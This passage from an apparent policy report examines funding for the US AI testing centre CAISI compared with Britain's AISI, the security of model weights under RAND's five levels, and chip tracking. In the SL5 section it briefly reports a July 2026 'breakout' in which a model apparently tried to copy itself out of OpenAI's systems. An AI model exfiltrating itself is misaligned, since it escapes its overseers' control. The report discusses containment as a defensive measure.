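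IFP then adds 10 percent for other overheads. It sets contracts and grants at 10 percent of the resulting sum, and computing at 8 percent. Working backwards from $84 million with these percentages gives a staff of about 184. If the published figure for each task covers staff costs alone, the budget divides as follows.

| Task in IFP's estimate | Cost ($ million) | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
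| Bring AI expertise into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Leadership, operations and support | 12.7 | 36 |
| Extra overheads, contracts and computing | 19.3 | |
| Total | 84.0 | 184 |

The 36 people in leadership, operations and support amount to one for every four specialists, more than the one for every six to ten that IFP says it used. Either IFP counts some of these staff differently or its task figures are incomplete. IFP may also have counted some overheads twice, because the multiplier of 1.8 already includes the internal running costs of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. Without the extra 10 percent, the total would be about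 $76 million.

The two think tanks agree closely on the cost per employee but disagree about how many employees CAISI needs and how much work it should contract out.

| $ million a year | CNAS | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 34.2 | 64.7 |
| Extra overheads | | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| Computing | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Total | 59.2 | 84.0 |

CNAS would spend a third of the budget on contracts, grants, events and travel, while IFP would have CAISI's own staff do most of the work. A government can sign a contract sooner than it can recruit a team, but the expertise may leave when the contract ends. IFP's plan also covers more work, with enough staff to join research projects with the Pentagon's research agency, run competitions for programmers, and help set up a centre where banks and power companies can warn one another of AI-enabled attacks.

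Both estimates probably understate what the best researchers cost. IFP says senior researchers and team leaders would need salaries above the ordinary federal maximum, which special hiring rules allow, but it uses one salary for everyone. This overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. If 30 senior researchers cost twice as much as IFP assumes, the annual cost rises by at least $10.5 million.

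The America First Policy Institute's range of $50–100 million covers both totals, but a range that wide would fit most reasonable designs.

IFP also estimated that a smaller centre would cost $26 million a year. By the same method, it would employ nearly 60 people. It could test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers and write basic standards. It would meet with industry twice a year, but it could not help companies protect their technology from theft or add AI emergencies to industry standards.

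IFP argues that $84 million would be an "exceptional return on investment", since it is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter aircraft. The comparison shows that the sum is small relative to the defence budget. It does not show what the return would be, because neither think tank estimated how much harm the testing would prevent.

### What Congress has provided

The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. For fiscal year 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it. In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies update their computer systems, awarded it another $10 million. Agencies must usually repay these awards in full within five years. By November 2025, according to CNAS, the fund had transferred almost 60 percent of the second award and NIST had already repaid 20 percent. CNAS could not tell which account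 the repayments came from, but thought it might have been the original $10 million.

Congress passed no new spending bill for 2025 and extended the previous year's levels, which implicitly gave the institute another $10 million. For 2026, President Trump proposed cutting NIST's whole budget by almost a third, and the Senate proposed $6 million for CAISI. The final agreement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, again allowed "up to" $10 million, which limits the funding but doesn't guarantee any.

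The president asked for $27 million for 2027, slightly more than IFP's estimate for the smaller centre. This consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than their predecessors at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

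Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives $1.1 billion for NIST and no figure for the centre. The 2026 agreement gave NIST $1.85 billion, though the two totals may not cover the same accounts. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and negotiations continue.

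The administration could find money without waiting for Congress. IFP points out that NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion and that managers can move about 70 percent of it between projects. An $84 million centre would take about a ninth of that flexible money, leaving less for other NIST research. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could buy tests from CAISI or lend it staff. IFP considers purchases and staff loans too piecemeal to support even the smaller centre.

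By IFP's method, $10 million would pay for about 22 employees, including their computing and contracts, and $15 million for about 33. Actual staffing could differ, since the centre may employ people on other terms or borrow them from elsewhere.

### How much more Britain spends

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) lists £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The later funding is meant to maintain current operations. The £60 million doesn't rise with prices, so with inflation at 2 percent it would be worth about 6 percent less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27. DSIT treats all these figures as a guide because it may move money between programmes. Even so, AISI can plan four years ahead, while CAISI did not know in December 2026 what it would receive for a fiscal year that had begun in October.

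Published comparisons of the two budgets differ widely. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in a newsletter about AI policy, gives AISI "almost six times" the funding of CAISI. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The disagreement comes mainly from the loan. Transformer spreads the $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund over two years and counts $15 million a year for CAISI, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress. The choice of British budget year also matters. With the pound at $1.33, the possible ratios are:

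| AISI budget | CAISI at $10 million | CAISI at $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025/26) | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| £60 million (2026/27 onwards) | 8.0 | 5.3 |

The ratio of ten that people sometimes quote is too high on any of these figures. The ratio of eight is a better guide to lasting support because CAISI has to repay the loan.

IFP also compares the two as shares of government spending, and concludes that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain. That looks too high. Britain's £66 million is 0.005 percent of its public spending, which is about £1.3 trillion a year. The same share of the US federal budget, about $7 trillion, would be roughly $350 million. IFP may have counted only part of British spending. The gap is large on either figure, but it reflects British priorities more than how much testing the United States needs, since testing a model costs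 about the same in a large country as in a small one.

### CAISI's changes of name and leadership

The centre has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department dropped the original name in June 2025 and told the centre to focus on national security and foreign AI. By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation is still more familiar.

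No law establishes the centre or defines its duties, so an administration can change or abolish it without asking Congress. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to that company was part of the reason for his removal. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily and still held both posts in November.

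The White House has meanwhile taken more control of the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by the news website The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

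Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to a White House office informally. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. A testing body can gain influence over decisions while outsiders lose confidence in its reports.

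### What the two bodies have found

Comparing the United States and Britain is close to a natural experiment. Both countries founded their testing bodies in 2023, rely on voluntary access, have tested models from the same American companies, and have agreed to share research and testing. But the British body has far more money and, by Transformer's count, more than three times the staff.

Britain has the better published results. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and testing. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. These are weaknesses that the developer can repair, such as a way around the model's safeguards. Finding them before release is a more useful measure of an evaluator's performance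 than its budget.

This measure is still incomplete. The developer writes the card and chooses what to include. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, and some of its work may be classified. Since June 2026 it has also been under orders not to publish its model assessments. A count of vulnerabilities also doesn't show how much harm the repairs prevented, because one weakness might have allowed a serious attack and another might never have been exploited.

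Part of the gap may come from CAISI's instructions, which include testing foreign models for hidden flaws and propaganda. None of that work would appear in an American company's system card. If a centre with 30 people spent half its time on Chinese models, it would have the equivalent of 15 people working on American ones.

Lack of skill is a less likely explanation. According to Transformer, CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making language models follow human intentions. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's models a few days before the government restricted them in 2026, but its findings seem to have had little effect on that decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members debated among themselves.

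AISI has no regulatory powers either, so legal authority cannot account for its better record. But it does have a settled place in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, as interim director. A company that gives AISI early access can expect AISI's findings to reach decision-makers, and to be dealing with the same institution next year.

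In the United States, by contrast, the Commerce Department removed the details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website in May 2026 without explanation. A developer has less reason to build a close working relationship with a centre whose director, instructions and agreements may change within months.

The effects of funding and stability are hard to separate with only two countries to compare. A larger budget helps attract good staff, who make an institution more useful to ministers and so give them a reason to protect its budget. Britain's voluntary testing body has found real weaknesses in frontier models on about £60 million a year, but CAISI might not do equally well with the same money and its present management. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, expects that raising CAISI's budget to $20 million would let it do roughly what it does now,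 somewhat better.

### Why thorough tests are becoming more expensive

Both American estimates allow between $5 million and $6 million for computing, which may not be enough. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests may understate how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI wants readers of cyber risk estimates to consider how much computing the testers used. Otherwise developers and officials may release a model because its test ended too soon to show what it can do.

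An evaluation with a small budget can miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a particular system on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will probably conclude that the model can't do it. The chance of at least one success rises to 40 percent with ten attempts and 92 percent with 50, so an attacker who can pay for 50 attempts will probably break in using a model that the tester may have judged incapable.

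Assuming each attempt costs $100 in computing, testing one model with 50 attempts at each of 200 cybersecurity tasks would cost $1 million. At that rate, CNAS's computing budget would cover five models a year, and tests in areas other than cybersecurity would cost extra.

Testing becomes more expensive as models become able to complete longer tasks. GPT-4, released in 2023, could complete software tasks that take a person about five minutes, according to figures CNAS cites. GPT-5, released in 2025, could complete tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes, about 27 times as long. A test hard enough for a newer model therefore takes longer to run, and experts need more time to design it and check the results.

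CAISI would probably also have to keep replacing its tests. IFP assumes instead that CAISI can build most of them in the first few years and then use them for many more without major changes, which would free staff for other work. But as scores approach the maximum, it becomes hard to tell from a test which model is more capable. On one well-known set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 answered 36 percent correctly in 2023, OpenAI's o1 answered 77 percent a year later, and GPT-5 reached 85 percent in 2025. A practice network for cyberattacks may stay useful for longer than a list of questions.

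If computing cost ten times what the two think tanks assumed, CNAS's total would rise from $59 million to $104 million, and IFP's from $84 million to about $135 million. That is still little for a national government. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, more than two thousand times either total. But CAISI could not absorb the increase on its present budget, since $50 million of computing is five times its annual appropriation.

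Evaluating AI models still costs little compared with what the industry spends, but a fixed budget will buy less certainty each year. A government that pays for only a quick test may be worse informed than it realises, because a reassuring result can mean either that the model is safe or that the testers ran out of money before finding a problem. This weakens the argument that even a very small testing body is a harmless precaution. Such a body's reports would have to state the computing budget and explain what an attacker with more money might achieve.

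### Evaluators outside government

Private organisations can do some of the evaluation of AI models. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, produced the figures on the length of software tasks. Such groups can pay staff more freely than a government, and a change of president does not remove their directors, but they depend on what companies choose to show them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot but may be able to share little of it. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's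 August risk report had understated the acceleration.

No outsider could have reached these conclusions from published test scores alone. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since competitors would value details of how a company speeds up its research. Readers can therefore see METR's estimate but cannot check most of the evidence for it. They have to trust METR's judgement, and METR had to rely on Anthropic for the data.

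A few days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on its observations of current models. METR's assessment may have influenced the announcement, but the timing alone is not enough to show that it did.

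A government evaluator could reduce the problem of redaction. Officials with security clearances could read the full evidence, question the company and tell ministers whether the published summary was fair, without giving competitors the details. They would need a right of access or the company's consent, and enough expertise to understand the evidence. Private auditors could do part of this work if the law required developers to use them, as Illinois will require of large developers from 2028. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license such auditors and would require frontier developers to employ one, but companies could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

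## Security assessments: protecting model weights from theft

Discovering that a model is dangerous helps much less if someone has already stolen its weights. The developer can postpone the release, but the thief can run the model at once, without safeguards or monitoring. Winter and Bullock therefore regard weight security as a way to keep options open, including the option to withhold a dangerous model.

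Nobody can get back stolen weights for good, because a thief can make any number of copies and hide them abroad. Running a stolen model also costs far less than training one. According to RAND (2024), a research institute with long ties to US national security agencies, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than a cent per thousand words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only chips and a description of the model's structure, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

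### RAND's five security levels

Those figures come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, which is still the main assessment of how to prevent such a theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and lists 38 methods of attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. The researchers found real cases of nearly all of them, mostly in attacks on other kinds of organisation.

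The experts then helped to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each group of attackers would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. There are five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each defence is generally in the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using the method it blocks, and each level also includes all the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main defences it adds |
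|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, access logs, two-step login, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, a log of every sensitive action, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, expert mock attacks |
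| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, processors that keep weights encrypted during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

From SL4 upwards, the critical defences are in hardware, because the most capable attackers may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. One such defence is the limit on outgoing data. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in under three minutes over a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second. If the hardware let through only one megabyte a second, copying would take 23 days, which would give security staff time to notice. The slower connection could still carry more than 100,000 words of answers a second.

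The higher levels also require independent layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether limiting outgoing data would be effective and whether it would harm legitimate use. The descriptions of SL4 and SL5 are therefore compromises between conflicting opinions. They are useful for finding gaps in a company's defences, but meeting them would not prove that the company could keep out a determined state.

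### Cost and lead time

RAND puts no price on the levels, noting only that cost and effort rise significantly from one to the next. It is more specific about time. In 2024 RAND named eight urgent steps and thought a developer could complete most of them within about a year:

- write a security plan that covers every serious threat to the weights
- keep all copies on a few monitored systems
- reduce the number of people who can reach them
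- make the weights hard to copy through the software that uses them
- set up a programme to detect disloyal or compromised employees
- build several layers of defence
- hire outsiders to carry out realistic mock attacks
- use processors that keep the weights encrypted while the model runs.

Encrypting the weights while they are in use is the hardest of these steps, because the technology was not yet ready for large-scale use in 2024. The others mainly take staff time and make work less convenient. Any company with valuable trade secrets would have reason to take them, even if it thought its models were harmless. Yet frontier developers had not fully carried them out by 2024. Either the steps were more inconvenient than they appear, or companies were underestimating the danger.

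Protection against the most capable states takes much longer. RAND estimated that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install. It also judged that in 2024 nobody could protect an internet-connected model from these attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also projects that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would take years.

The only published cost estimate for SL5, the highest level, appears to be a rough one in Nevo's 2025 proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which says full-scale SL5 data centres would require "tens of billions" in funding. Part of that would pay for chips, buildings and power that the country might want anyway, and Nevo does not say how much the security alone would add. There seem to be no comparable estimates for bringing a developer up to SL2, SL3 or SL4.

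Slower research may be a greater burden than construction costs. According to RAND, a developer at SL4 has to give up much more productivity and convenience than at lower levels. At SL5, researchers would do most of their work with the weights on an isolated network, under rules that stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. The experts disagreed most about measures of this kind, and nobody has published a measurement of how much they would slow research.

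### Which levels are no-regret

Suppose that losing its best model to a competitor would cost a company $500 million in sales, and that better security lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by four percentage points. The security then saves $20 million a year on average, so it is a no-regret measure if its yearly cost, including lost working time, is less than that.

Now suppose that SL5 protection adds $5 billion to the cost of a data centre that lasts ten years, or $500 million a year. If it lowers the chance of theft by the same four points, it pays for itself only if a theft would do at least $12.5 billion of damage. A commercial loss of that size is possible, but the argument for spending the money would normally depend on preventing harm to national security or public safety. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

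SL1 and SL2 are no-regret for any frontier developer, because they are mostly good practice that a large company needs to protect its customers and secrets. Most of SL3 probably qualifies too, because industrial spies and disgruntled employees also threaten ordinary businesses, and the main defences against them are organisational. It is less clear how far a company can restrict access before its researchers lose more time than the protection is worth.

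SL4 is better described as low-regret. It protects trade secrets from state-backed thieves, but a company that expected AI to remain an ordinary technology would probably not accept the loss of productivity. Building complete SL5 facilities is a large bet that models will become important enough for a state to make stealing them a top priority. Designing such facilities and testing their parts costs far less, but the lead time is long, so this work has to begin before anyone knows whether the bet is right. This division broadly matches Clark's distinction between deeper investment in security and a massive increase.

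Whether a security measure is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss from a theft. Nevo points out that a company suffers only part of the harm, and that one company acting alone may fall behind competitors that spend less on security. A measure can therefore be worthwhile for the country but unprofitable for the company that pays for it.

### The level that developers meet

Developers' commitments have mostly fallen well short of SL5. According to Nevo, in 2025 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI promised no specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

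*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's security standard for models that need stronger protection. The standard is meant to protect model weights from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that rely on broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that use new techniques against a chosen target. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard later, especially if AI began to speed up its own development dramatically.

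AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI companies' safety practices, criticised an exception in Anthropic's policy for some employees with access to the systems that process weights. Outside attackers can often take over an employee's account, so a company whose weights many employees could steal is also vulnerable to many outsiders. For the same reason, the SL3 measures against insiders also help protect against outside attackers.

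By late 2026 the leading companies were probably still at about SL3 or slightly below it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers as a group at roughly that level. In December the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither fully met SL3.

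The evidence behind the ratings is limited. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that they came from two unnamed people and that Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. An outsider can easily miss a defence that a company keeps secret. But Anthropic had itself admitted in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer had adequate protection against them. This admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness.

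### Preparing for the highest level

The most detailed work on SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. About 100 specialists take part in its technical work, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. In March 2026 it published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It aims to make developers able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it.

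The draft starts with what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, so that a company can decide later whether to accept the full restrictions. New chip security features, for example, take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chip maker is still designing the product. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can keep weights safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or has physical access to it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully meet this requirement because some of their protections depend on a separate processor.

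The draft also shows how SL5 could slow research. Any computer with direct access to the most sensitive weights would have to run inside an isolated enclave in a single building. People would carry larger transfers of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Developers who train one model across several distant data centres might have to change their methods or give up the practice. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough without government help.

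The same defences could also help contain a model that tries to copy itself out of a company's systems, a danger that the July 2026 breakout at OpenAI made less hypothetical. The draft treats such a model as a kind of disloyal insider but does not yet include measures specific to that case.

The task force is also building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to a staff profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. These prototypes should give a better idea of the costs, which the draft's readers will need to judge whether the full system is affordable.

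Ordinary data-centre standards leave gaps even below SL5. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring tools from normal office networks may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Shutting down part of the system to deal with an intruder is also expensive, because valuable chips stand idle. FAI recommends adapting a proven government standard as a temporary solution. The SL5 Task Force has done so by writing its draft as a supplement to NIST's catalogue of security controls.

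Governments can start at low cost by sharing intelligence and experience with AI companies, as CSET recommends. Companies can also share information with agencies, which may not know about the attacks companies see on their own systems. Winter and Bullock propose that the federal government write voluntary security standards and then make compliance a condition of grants and contracts, as the Pentagon already does for its suppliers. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, would go further and require companies to improve their security.

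To avoid committing the full sum at the start, Nevo proposes that the government first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small prototypes that can run models but not train them, and only afterwards build full-size facilities. In an emergency, the prototypes could also house a model whose dangers were discovered only after training. Nevo also proposes that government hackers test important AI systems every quarter, using methods that private testing firms can't imitate.

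A survey of specialists gives some support to this order. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society which measures were most important and which offered the best value for money. The specialists ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as most important, and put two kinds of protective hardware in the top ten. The top three measures for value were much simpler: a shared library of security tools and guidance, specifications for expert mock attacks, and plans for responding to break-ins. A system for sharing threat information and incident reports scored well on both lists.

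These are opinions about cost-effectiveness, not findings based on measured costs or benefits. Gekker and colleagues also disclose that several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations. One of them, Dan Lahav, co-founded the company and also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. RAND had independent reviewers check the newer paper with this conflict in mind. The most cautious reading is that specialists think many useful steps would cost far less than a new data centre.

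### Known break-ins and hidden ones

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both can be true if a leak by someone who already had access does not count as theft.

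Attackers have repeatedly reached other parts of AI companies. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Unauthorised use is less serious than copying a model's weights, because the developer can cut off access. But this breach happened on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model, which it considered too dangerous for general use.

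CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI in September. RAND's levels date from 2024 and rate attackers by the people and money they had then. If a few researchers with a good model can now do what once took a larger team, a company may need stronger defences to stay equally safe.

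The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the most advanced intruders often remain undiscovered for years. If an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen a particular model, and that such a theft would become public one time in ten, the lack of a report should lower the estimate only to about 28 percent. If thefts became public nine times in ten, the estimate would fall to about 4 percent.

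Expert assessment can partly make up for the missing data, since specialists know about secret cases and can recognise a missing defence, but it cannot establish how often attacks succeed. RAND's ratings estimate how well each method would work against an average company with basic protection, so they do not measure how much safer a company becomes by moving from SL2 to SL3. Calculating *r*, the share of the expected loss that better security prevents, requires that difference. Realistic mock attacks on the same company before and after an improvement would provide some evidence, although the testers might not have the secret methods of the most capable states.

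The uncertainty leads some people to think that protection against states is hopeless, or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, accepts that attackers have large advantages, since they need to succeed only once and can choose among many ways in. He still thinks that preventing theft is sometimes worth the effort and that weights are good candidates for protection. Weights can take up several terabytes, which makes them much harder to remove unnoticed than a document.

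### Ways around weight security

Protecting a model's weights from theft is pointless if its developer publishes them. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability scarce therefore also has to consider what developers release, including those in other countries.

Secrets about how to build a model are harder to protect than the model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways such knowledge can leak. An employee may pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation, and a visitor may see one on a screen. A competitor that learns enough of these techniques can train a similar model without stealing the weights, though it would still need the chips and the data.

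Stolen weights may also lose value. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop increasing what they spend on training and instead use more computation each time a model is run. A thief would save only the cost of training and would still have to pay the high running costs. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million to match in two years. This weakens the commercial motive for theft, but a state might still pay to run a stolen model for a few important cyberattacks. Security would still give more time to prepare before others have the same abilities.

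A competitor can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This requires only enough access to ask the stronger model many questions, not access to its weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

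Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in November 2026. Distillation is indeed common and is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones, and the officials' defence does not settle whether the six companies broke those terms. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

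Developers can make distillation harder by limiting queries per account and looking for suspicious patterns. Both measures appear in RAND's SL3, but neither can stop distillation completely while a model has millions of legitimate users. If a developer keeps a dangerous model for internal use, outsiders have no answers to copy, so a rival who wants that model has to break in.

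## Prototypes and measurement: tracking AI chips and their use

A rival that cannot steal a model or copy its answers has to train its own, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Most of the best ones come from one American company, Nvidia. Chips are also physical objects with serial numbers, so a government can hope to track them more easily than ideas. People use the term "compute tracking" for four measures, which are at very different stages.

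| Measure | What officials learn | Stage in December 2026 | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Who is training the largest models, and how they test and protect them | Proposed in 2024, dropped in 2025 | A few AI developers |
| Register of chips | Who owns each chip | Proposal, though Nvidia collects customer lists of its own | Chip makers, resellers and cloud companies |
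| Location checks | Roughly where each chip is | In use on some newer chips | Chip makers, and whoever runs the measuring servers |
| Workload checks | What kind of work the chips are doing | Early research | Research funders now, data centres later |

### Reports of large training runs

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, though long training runs usually achieve less than half that rate. At 40 percent of full speed, 30,000 H100s would need about three months to reach the threshold. The order also covered clusters of linked chips with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

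In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require companies to submit the reports regularly. Winter and Bullock estimated its burden at a few emails a year from about five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports, and stressed that the government would have to keep them secure. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

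Winter and Bullock think the administration is unlikely to write a replacement. They prefer a federal rule to state rules because states generally can't process such information securely. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would be a partial substitute. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. CNAS wants a fallback plan for compulsory testing that would also cover information sharing.

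A fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve and chips become cheaper. Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations. If the number needed fell by two thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, and its developer would not have to report it. Meanwhile, cheaper chips mean that ordinary companies can eventually afford 10^26 operations and would have to report models far behind the frontier. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, but those operations are not included in a count of training operations.

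Winter and Bullock would leave the definition to an agency, which can revise it faster than a legislature can pass a new law, though companies would lose some certainty. Earlier drafts of California's SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and legislators probably added the $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would not reach them. An agency also can't use its discretion to fix a mistake in the law itself. The EU's AI Act lets regulators decide much of what counts as a model with "systemic risk". But the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a developer who modifies a model has created a new one with its own duties.

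Of the four measures, reporting comes closest to being strictly no-regret, because the leading developers already test their models and the government could use the results even if AI proved harmless. Reporting poses little danger of surveillance, because the reports cover a few companies and their models, not the people who use them. A leak is a more serious worry, because an office that held a description of how every developer protects its weights would be an obvious target for spies. Officials would also have to rely on companies to report honestly, since they can't tell whether a company has left out a training run if they don't know how many chips it has.

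### Registers of chips

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, outlines a chip register that would list each chip's serial number, the company that bought it and the country or site where it is in use. Mobile phone networks have a similar system. Every phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones.

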